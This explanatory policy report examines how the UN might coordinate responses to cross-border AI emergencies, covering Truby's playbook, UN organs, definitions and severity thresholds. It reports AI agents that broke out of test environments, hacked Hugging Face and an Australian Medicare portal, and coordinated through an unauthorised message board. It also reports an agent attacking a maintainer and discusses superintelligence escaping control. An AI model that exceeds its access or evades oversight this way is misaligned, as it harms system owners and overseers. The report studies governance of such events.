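# The United Nations and International AI Emergencies: Who Should Coordinate, and How Emergency Powers over Digital Systems Can Be Kept Lawful and Reviewable

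## The proposal to prepare for AI emergencies through the United Nations

An AI emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens severe harm across borders, exceeds any one state's capacity to cope, and is known or credibly suspected to be caused by AI. Most AI failures fall well short of this. They are AI incidents, events in which a system causes or nearly causes harm but which companies, regulators and cybersecurity agencies can handle through ordinary procedures.

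At the start of an AI emergency, a government would need to know who can declare it, who speaks to the public and to other governments, and who can order a company to slow or stop a service. It would probably have to act before anyone knew the cause. Card payments might be failing and ambulances going to the wrong addresses, and all of it could look like an ordinary outage. National law answers some of these questions within a country, but far fewer across borders. A minister in Nairobi can tell Kenyan networks to block an AI service that runs from a data centre in Virginia, but cannot order the operator to switch it off.

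Jon Truby holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME in December 2025, he proposed that governments agree on an emergency plan in advance and place it within the United Nations, so that rival coalitions do not each build their own.

### Truby's playbook

The plan, which Truby calls a playbook, has five parts. The first is a common set of triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials know when a routine incident has become serious enough for an international alert. The triggers must cover cases in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, because forensic certainty may come late or never. The second part is a named global coordinator who can convene governments quickly, supported by technical experts, police and disaster specialists. The third is a set of reporting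 systems that work with one another, so that countries and companies can pass on essential information in minutes, not days. The fourth is crisis communication through authenticated analogue methods such as radio, since false messages may be flooding people's feeds. The fifth is a list of measures to keep essential services running and contain the harm, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

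Each country would also name a contact point available at all hours, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and register trusted senders whose alerts can still get through when systems are unstable. Governments would hold joint exercises on waves of disinformation, model failures, and outages that spread from one sector to another.

The parts of the playbook require very different amounts of authority. A severity scale requires almost none, but a containment measure requires a good deal, because somebody must have the legal power to slow a commercial service. Truby lists such measures without naming who would order them. His coordinator's role is to convene, and the power to give orders apparently stays with national governments, which is presumably why he asks them to review their emergency laws.

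Truby argues that international law already has the components needed to handle AI emergencies, in its rules on health emergencies, nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime, and that states need only agree how and when to use them. He says explicitly that he does not want a "new global super agency".

Truby describes a narrower gap than the article's title suggests. He assumes that cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators already have procedures for attacks and outages, and that what is missing is a plan against "social panic and a breakdown in trust, diplomacy, and basic communication". The blog Naked Capitalism, introducing its copy of VoxEU's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), objected that the TIME article "bizarrely depicts the real risk as panic" and overlooks breakdowns that nobody can readily fix. Truby does not treat panic as the only danger, since the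 playbook includes containment. But the objection is partly right, because his confidence in existing technical procedures looks less secure after July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked another company's platform. Procedures for outages and human attackers may not fit an event like that.

### The reasons for choosing the UN

Truby gives his reasons for the UN in one short paragraph, which contains six premises:

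1. An AI emergency will not respect alliances.
2. A UN mechanism would include more states than a coalition, meaning a group of chosen states that acts without universal membership.
3. A UN mechanism would reduce duplication among rival coalitions.
4. The UN would give technical help to countries without advanced AI capacity (the computing power, staff, access to models and legal reach that a state needs to detect and contain an AI failure), so that a handful of major powers would not carry the whole burden.
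5. A UN role would add legitimacy, which is the right to direct others or to have one's guidance count with them, as distinct from the mere power to do so.
6. A UN role would add constraint on extraordinary powers, which must be lawful, proportionate and reviewable.

Each of these premises could be false even if the others are true. If an emergency does cut across alliances, rivals must be able to talk to each other, but two rivals can arrange that without the UN. Universal membership brings wider inclusion almost automatically, though a state can attend meetings without taking part in the response. The predictions of less duplication and more technical help depend on how states will behave and what they will pay for. Premise 6 combines a norm with a forecast. Few people would deny that emergency powers over networks used by billions should be lawful and open to review, but it does not follow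 that a UN body would make them so, and a national court might do it better.

In a second TIME article, Truby extends the argument to superintelligence, an AI that could reason, persuade, code and plan better than any human team. According to the summary in the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he considers how people might negotiate with such a system once it had escaped human control, and who could legitimately speak for humanity. He bases the case for preparing in advance on general principles of international law, including due diligence and the prevention of cross-border harm. He again proposes a UN-backed framework. It would settle in advance which signs should raise the alarm, what counts as a crisis and how to shut a system down, and it would leave communication and containment to one authorised channel.

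That last item would require more of states than anything in the December article. A coordinator who convenes governments leaves each free to act alone, but a single authorised channel works only if governments and companies don't open their own. The company that built the system, or the state where it runs, would have strong reasons to open one. The case for exclusivity is also stronger here, because a system able to bargain could set governments against one another. Truby himself raises a difficulty for any such plan, warning that a superintelligence would have absorbed vast amounts of human knowledge and would likely have anticipated the human response. The system may well have read any plan that states publish.

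### Preparedness and prevention

Both articles are about preparedness, meaning what states have agreed, staffed and rehearsed before an emergency so that they do not have to improvise a response during it. One example is knowing which official in another capital will answer a call in the middle of the night. Prevention, such as testing a model before its release, makes an emergency less likely. Truby classes most existing AI governance as prevention, including the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the G7's Hiroshima process.

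Incident reporting is somewhere between the two, and it is easy to overrate. The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reports, "but reporting is not response". It adds that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A government can receive a prompt, accurate report and still have nobody assigned to act on it.

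People who work on other kinds of disaster are familiar with this problem. In a July 2026 commentary on disaster law, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the law must reflect the separate stages of disaster management and called for long-term commitments to prevention. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years in emergency humanitarian response, repeats Truby's opening questions almost word for word and calls the challenge "not merely technical but fundamentally institutional". Its models are humanitarian coordination, pandemic plans and disaster protocols, which set up systems in advance that can operate under pressure and uncertainty.

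### The UN's organs and the G7

Truby does not specify which part of the UN he has in mind, and the parts differ greatly in what they can do.

The General Assembly includes all 193 member states, each with one vote. It can debate almost anything, create new bodies and approve the UN's budget, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each of them can veto substantive decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to international peace, it can make decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that bind every member state. The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by the Secretary-General. It can convene, mediate and advise, but it cannot order a state to do anything. The specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the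 International Telecommunication Union, are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets, and they have only the crisis powers their members have given them.

UN anchoring means giving a UN body the lasting task of convening, coordinating, assisting or directing the response to an AI emergency. What this means in practice depends mostly on which body is chosen. An office in the Secretariat could call a meeting within hours but couldn't order anyone to act. The Security Council could give such orders unless a permanent member objected, and the two countries with the most advanced AI companies are both permanent members.

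The G7 is the best-known alternative. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. China is not a member. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and a different member presides each year. Its leaders' agreements are politically but not legally binding.

### What the UN does on AI now

The UN has two standing bodies devoted to AI governance, a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue, and neither is tasked with handling emergencies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces both to recommendations in a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body. Member states committed to both at a summit that month.

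The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members and is meant to give all countries the same evidence. It makes no policy recommendations. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and it can also examine particular events. In September 2026 it published a brief on the July breakout of OpenAI's agents, describing how they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief helps governments learn from the breakout, but it came two months after the event, too late to help anyone with the initial response.

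The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, civil society and researchers. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and hold open discussions on AI governance. That wording gives the Dialogue no power to declare an emergency or coordinate a response, and a forum that meets for two days a year could hardly do either.

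The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September 2026 at a ministerial briefing chaired by Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister of France, which held the Council's presidency. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit.

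Several speakers asked for measures in Truby's playbook. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three global threats. Most of his remedies were preventive: licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, without saying who should run it. The proposals from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closest to preparedness. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he urged rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure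 operators and technical experts could share information about emerging threats. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concentrated on narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and on ways for states to verify what frontier models can do.

The United States rejected the direction of the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CSIS records that the United States had already told the Council a year earlier, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, that it opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives.

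China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, backed the UN as the main channel for global AI governance and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He criticised exclusive "small circles" of states that force others to take sides. China is not relying only on the UN, however. Fu also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that China initiated.

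Other powers were divided too. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies could not prevent disaster alone, but said that Britain would pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, which it will lead in 2027.

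With two permanent members speaking in this way, a binding Council decision on AI emergencies looks out of reach for now. Truby's proposal does not obviously need one, since a severity scale and a list of contact points require neither a new structure nor a Chapter VII resolution. Recent American conduct also suggests that the United States might accept them. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries announced a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents at the end of a summit in Washington, three days after the Council met, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. The United States will therefore accept a crisis channel with its main rival, which supports Truby's claim that a response must reach across alliances. But the two countries agreed on this channel outside the UN, which weakens the inference that the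 UN must host the response.

On 24 November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further, telling the Council that states should work toward "a multilateral framework for AI risk management" with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He listed common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. These are mainly preventive measures, and he named no emergency coordinator. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press the idea when the Global Dialogue meets in May.

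## What counts as an international AI emergency

Governments have to agree on what an AI emergency is before they can respond to one jointly. Truby's definition has four conditions: the event is extraordinary, AI is its known or suspected cause, it risks severe cross-border harm, and it is too large for any single country to handle.

### The four conditions

The word "extraordinary" excludes the failures that regulators, courts and engineers deal with every week, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. The word "event" also excludes harm that builds up over years, because there is no date on which anyone could declare it. Some of the worst effects of AI may be of this kind.

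The causal condition is broad. AI need only be one of several plausible causes, whether through its development, use or malfunction. "Development" covers an accident in a company's own tests before a model's public release. "Use" covers people who use a working system to cause harm, and "malfunction" covers a system that fails unintentionally. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses similar wording. Its 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Truby makes no exception for military AI. States with advanced weapons would probably insist on one, as the EU did when it excluded military systems from its AI Act.

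Under the third condition the harm need not have happened yet, but Truby sets no numerical threshold for "severe". "Cross-border" could mean that the harm must fall on several countries, or only that the cause lies in one country and the harm in another. Suppose a system running in Virginia cuts off electricity across Kenya and nowhere else. Only the second meaning makes this an international emergency, and it seems the better one, since Kenya cannot reach the system without American help.

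The capacity condition is the least clear. If "any single country" means every country, including the United States and China, very little will qualify. If it means whichever country suffers the harm, much more will, because small states can cope with less. A loss of $1 billion is modest for the United States but roughly twice the annual output of Tonga. A workable compromise would be to ask whether any affected state could end the harm with its own staff, equipment and legal powers. Even a rich government can be unable to do so if the servers are abroad, beyond its legal reach, and the operator won't answer.

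### Neighbouring categories

An AI incident differs from an AI emergency mainly in degree. The other neighbouring categories differ in kind, and a single event can belong to several of them.

A cyberattack is a hostile act against a computer system, and governments usually want to know who was behind it. An AI emergency needs no attacker, though it can involve one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that was both a cyberattack and an AI incident. A state-sponsored group with links to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. It was hardly an AI emergency in Truby's sense, because Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

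An ordinary outage differs from an AI emergency in its cause, which often becomes known last. A disaster is closer to an AI emergency. The OECD's 2024 paper defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources, which is nearly Truby's capacity condition. But an AI emergency must cross a border, which a disaster need not, and it can be a risk rather than something that has already happened.

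The Security Council determines whether a "threat to the peace" exists under Article 39 of the UN Charter. This finding does not require that AI be involved or that a state be unable to cope. The Council might not find a threat to the peace even if a malfunctioning AI model overwhelmed hospitals in ten countries, and it could find one in a weapons programme that relies on AI before any emergency began.

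### Existing thresholds and severity scales

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI services.

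China's cybersecurity standards committee sorts AI-service security incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content security, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It ranks their severity by the importance of the services and data affected, the losses to business and the harm to society. The draft guide had four grades, which Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* translates as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. Under the final guide, providers report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and the rest routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. "Level 3 and above" presumably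 covers every grade except the lowest, since Level 1 is normally the gravest on Chinese scales.

Western rules also tell companies what to report and how fast, but they draw the line in other places.

| Rule | What companies report | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| China's guide for generative AI | Incidents at Level 3 and above | Immediately |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms |
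| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", with thresholds such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

These rules set out when a company must inform its own regulator, but none of them marks the start of an international emergency. A report to California, for example, does not reach the Australian government.

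The thresholds also differ enormously. Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they compare with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale whose top level starts at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. That death threshold is 20,000 times California's. Two governments could both call an event "catastrophic" and mean very different levels of harm, which is a good reason to agree on a scale beforehand.

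Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the research group Arcadia Impact, looked for events that such rules would miss. They found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require harm to have already occurred. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights (the files needed to run it) counts only once it has led to death, injury or damage. Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance, by contrast, make firms add up incidents that share a root cause and set measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

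The group then built an alternative with eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the event is in scope. Three kinds of event then trigger immediate escalation, even if they have done no harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. For all other events, the assessor looks for a pattern of related incidents and scores the severity of the harm from 1 to 5, then checks whether containment needs international coordination, whether the damage is irreversible and whether the event was a near miss. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

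The group tested the criteria on ten incidents, most of them real and well documented. It rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The five included Russian influence campaigns and a wave of sexualised deepfakes, which the chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. None of the five stopped a country from functioning. "Escalate" therefore has a much lower threshold than Truby's emergency, although both are supposed to identify events that need international coordination. The test was small, and the group did its own scoring, which it admits other assessors might have done differently.

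### Three real cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI says the intrusion was an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve their test problems. The agents also got into other systems, according to *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026).

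More troubling, OpenAI had missed several warning signs weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Its agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May, though Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported this only in September. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible for the July intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

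The intrusion was extraordinary, and AI caused it. But the harm was not severe by any of the scales above, and the companies contained it without help from a group of governments, so it was an AI incident rather than an emergency. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, it would probably have gone straight to "escalate" as a loss of control by the developer. However, the one loss-of-control case in their test, an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, was rated only an alert, so "loss of control" will need its own definition.

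In the second case, on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

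OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The case crossed a border in the wider sense, because an American company's agent entered an Australian system, but it was not an emergency, because the harm was limited and Australia could deal with it. The breach may not have been isolated. When the prime minister raised it in a speech at the UN in September, three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

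A better definition would not have helped Australia. For 83 days its government had nothing to apply a definition to, and it then lost most of the next nine days inside its own agencies. Truby's more modest proposal of a contact point staffed at all hours would have saved some of those nine days, but none of the earlier 83, because it can't help until the company calls.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and broadcasters went off air. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The outage does not meet the causal condition, because AI played no part in it, but it closely resembled the opening scene of Truby's article, in which payments fail and ambulances go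 astray.

If the CrowdStrike outage happened today, officials would very likely suspect AI within the first hour. Many companies now write and test software with AI tools, so it is hard to rule out AI as a possible cause of any large software failure. Under Truby's suspicion clause, almost every big outage would therefore meet the causal condition, at least for a few hours. CrowdStrike identified its faulty update within hours, and an alert based on suspicion of AI should have ended then, but Truby describes only how an alert would begin.

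The outage also reveals a gap in the capacity condition. An event can exceed every state's capacity even when states could not fix it by acting together. Staff often had to restart the computers by hand, one at a time, and governments could not have repaired them, alone or together. The definition would be more useful if it also required that coordination would help.

### Harm without a first day, and danger without harm

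An AI emergency could develop without a clear starting date. Suppose that chatbots are gradually making some of their users ill, but no user's conversation is alarming enough to report and no country has noticed a sudden change. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that share rose to 0.10 per cent over a year and the number of users stayed the same, the weekly figure would grow by more than 200,000 people.

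Some AI harm crosses borders all the time. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, and neither their own criteria nor the laws they criticise can handle it. If constant harm is enough to trigger an alert, the alert never ends and people stop paying attention to it, but if it isn't, nobody ever considers the problem. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banking, where firms expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a limit they set in advance. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously and set the level at which they must report a rise. At present OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional snapshots of overlapping but different things, so nobody can combine their figures.

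Even with good monitoring, Truby's plan is poorly suited to slow harms. Contact points staffed at night and authenticated radio broadcasts are for situations in which hours matter. When a harm has taken a year to develop, regulators have time to investigate and parliaments have time to legislate. It would become an AI emergency only if the rate of harm suddenly jumped.

The second hypothetical is the reverse of the first, because the danger can be dated but has not yet caused harm. During tests, a company discovers that its unreleased model could guide someone without training through making a biological weapon. The model certainly creates a risk of severe harm across borders, and it is hard to call the situation ordinary. Whether the danger exceeds a country's capacity depends on who can obtain such a model. While the weights are secure, the company can contain the danger alone or perhaps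 with its government's help. No single state can contain it if a thief has copied the weights or a rival is about to publish a similar model for anyone to download.

A milder case occurred in May 2025, when Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous capability threshold and tightened its security and safeguards as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require its own developers to adopt this kind of policy, in which a company sets thresholds and countermeasures in advance. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The policies are therefore prevention in Truby's sense, and a discovery that a company can still contain this way also belongs under prevention.

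Gomez and colleagues give three conditions under which a government should be told of a danger before it does harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They apply these conditions mainly to models already in use, but the same conditions would cover the theft of a model's weights from a laboratory. They also explain why such a theft should set off an alert when a worrying test result usually should not. Health officials follow a similar principle when they report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization at once.

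### The level of the threshold

A low threshold for declaring an emergency gets governments talking early, but it also produces false alarms, and after enough of them officials stop taking alerts seriously. A low threshold also gives governments an easy pretext for using emergency powers. If suspected AI involvement is enough to declare an emergency, a minister who wants a messaging service offline before an election can justify the shutdown by claiming to suspect that the service is spreading AI-generated rumours.

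This concern also applies to the choice of categories. AI-generated rumours can do real harm. *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Harm to Businesses and Disaster Response in China* (2026), an OECD monitoring page that does not represent the organisation's official views, describes fakes that moved share prices and disrupted emergency response. But an international scale that copied China's category of "content security" could also classify political speech as an AI incident, and democracies would have good reason to reject the scale.

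A high threshold avoids these abuses but delays action. If governments had to wait for proven harm that no country could manage, the agreed procedures would begin after the best chance of containment had passed. Acting early is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *H*, where *p* is the probability that AI is responsible, *H* is the harm that early action would prevent in that case, and *C* is the cost of acting. If early action would prevent $1 billion of harm, an alert that costs $1 million in staff time is justified when the probability exceeds 0.1 per cent, while suspending a service at a cost of $400 million is justified only above 40 per cent.

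No one will know these numbers during a crisis, and a government that wants the extra power will underestimate *C*. Still, the calculation is a reason to use more than one threshold. Governments could share information on a weak suspicion and reserve the word "emergency" for events that meet all four conditions on strong evidence. In early 2026, Chinese regulators took a limited step of this kind by restricting the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security, without treating it as a national emergency.

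An alert may not need to depend on whether AI was involved, since an operator can count the people affected long before it knows what went wrong. China's general rules on network incidents apply regardless of cause, covering attacks, software defects, hardware failures and force majeure, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). One of the thresholds is whether an incident affects the personal information of more than a million citizens, according to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

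Gomez and colleagues instead consider the cause first, with levels of confidence for doubtful cases. Their test on ten incidents shows the danger of this approach. One incident was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and their method classified it as "discard". That may well have been right, since the accused already knew some toxicology, but a real attack in which AI played a role could look just the same at first.

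The cause matters much more once governments move from talking to containment. Slowing an AI service will not restore a power grid that a storm knocked out, and it will harm everyone who relies on the service. A sensible rule would let the scale of the harm trigger an alert, but require credible evidence that a particular system is the cause before anyone restricts it. Much of that evidence will be in the developer's logs. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting mainly because developers can usually see a danger before anyone else and have the least incentive to report it.

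## What the United Nations could do in an AI emergency

A UN body could take on four tasks in an AI emergency, each demanding more of governments than the one before. It could convene governments, companies and experts to agree on who does what. It could coordinate information by receiving alerts, checking them, passing them on and declaring that an emergency exists. It could assist a country that asks for help by sending people, equipment or money. Or it could issue orders that states must carry out, such as an order to cut off an AI service. Truby wants the UN to take on the first three tasks and leave orders to national governments.

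The UN and its agencies already do all of this in other kinds of emergency, so there is a record of what works and what tends to go wrong.

### Convening

Nothing in the UN Charter stops the Secretary-General from inviting governments to an emergency meeting on AI, but he has no agreed procedure for bringing the right people together quickly and holding them to their promises. António Guterres tried to create one, called the Emergency Platform, which he first suggested in 2021 and described in full in *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023). By then, the pandemic, the rising cost of living and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had prompted calls for the UN to play a larger part in coordinating aid (Stimson Center, 2024).

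The Platform was to be a set of procedures, not a new institution. The Secretary-General would activate it in a "complex global shock", an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and spreads from one sector to others. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing agency could deal with it. He would consult the president of the General Assembly, the governments and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council, but he would make the decision. National leaders, international lenders, companies and scientists would then meet and make specific commitments, such as money, experts or a change of policy. Staff from a pre-agreed roster would support them. The Platform would close after a fixed period unless the Secretary-General extended it.

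Guterres listed large-scale disruption in cyberspace among the possible shocks, so the Platform could have handled some AI emergencies. But his threshold was very high. His two examples from this century were the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, and he excluded national and regional crises without global consequences. If an AI system in Virginia cut off electricity across Kenya, the event could be an AI emergency without being a complex global shock. And by the time an AI failure had disrupted life for much of the world, it might well be too late for a meeting to help contain it.

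The Secretary-General has already convened governments in this way without any standing authority. In April 2022 Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and recruited six heads of state and government to champion its work. The General Assembly welcomed the group a month later. The Platform would therefore have added speed and predictability more than legal power. The group started work about two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. That may be quick enough to deal with grain prices, but it is far too slow to deal with a failing payment network.

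Guterres asked member states to give him standing authority to activate the Platform. They discussed the idea before the September 2024 summit, but the broad agreement they adopted there, the Pact for the Future, included only a much weaker version. Under the Pact's *Action 54(a)*, the Secretary-General is to "consider approaches" to strengthening the response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The commitment doesn't mention a Platform. UN staff formed an internal task team and wrote a short paper in the first half of 2025, and they planned to consult governments at the end of that year.

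Some states wanted the Pact to protect sovereignty more strongly. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in national affairs. The Assembly decided not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact by consensus. These states were not objecting to the Platform in particular, but they would probably have disliked a procedure that the Secretary-General could activate without asking them.

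Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that large forums working by consensus can respond to an AI crisis in time. It thinks they are useful for groundwork, such as a common vocabulary and agreed red lines, which diplomats can use later in private channels. But it says international organisations can prepare procedures without waiting for a treaty, and suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, acting within "existing authorities", write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The office could decide now whom to invite, who would brief them and how to authenticate the call, then rehearse the procedure with willing governments.

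No such protocol could compel anyone to attend. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke to the Security Council in September 2026, but they had weeks to prepare and good reason to appear. Lawyers for a company that may have just caused an emergency would advise its executives not to appear.

### Coordinating information

The most developed alert system in the UN family is for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state, each country keeps an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. When national officials learn of a worrying outbreak, they ask four questions:

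1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources without waiting for a notification. It can ask the government to verify those reports, and the government must reply within 24 hours. Governments do not always comply. The WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January.

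The WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Truby's definition of an AI emergency does not include the last condition. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the decision. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most of his committee had advised against it.

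When the World Health Organization's director-general declares an emergency, the director-general also issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, which expire after three months unless renewed. The director-general can declare an emergency over a government's objection but cannot make any state follow the recommendations. States would probably not have accepted the power to declare emergencies if it had included the power to make them act.

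The declaration's simplicity has been a problem. In January 2020 the expert committee on the new coronavirus met for two days and split, partly because it could only choose between an emergency and no emergency. The WHO declared one a week later. When states amended the regulations in 2024, they added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must need rapid, coordinated international action. It must also have spread widely, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The capacity test resembles Truby's, but it counts a high risk of failure as well as an actual failure. States did not adopt a proposed lower level for early warnings. An AI scale would need that level most, for alerts based on a weak suspicion.

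The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in the states that had rejected them, including the United States. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. An alert system for AI would have far more trouble without American participation, because so many leading developers are American.

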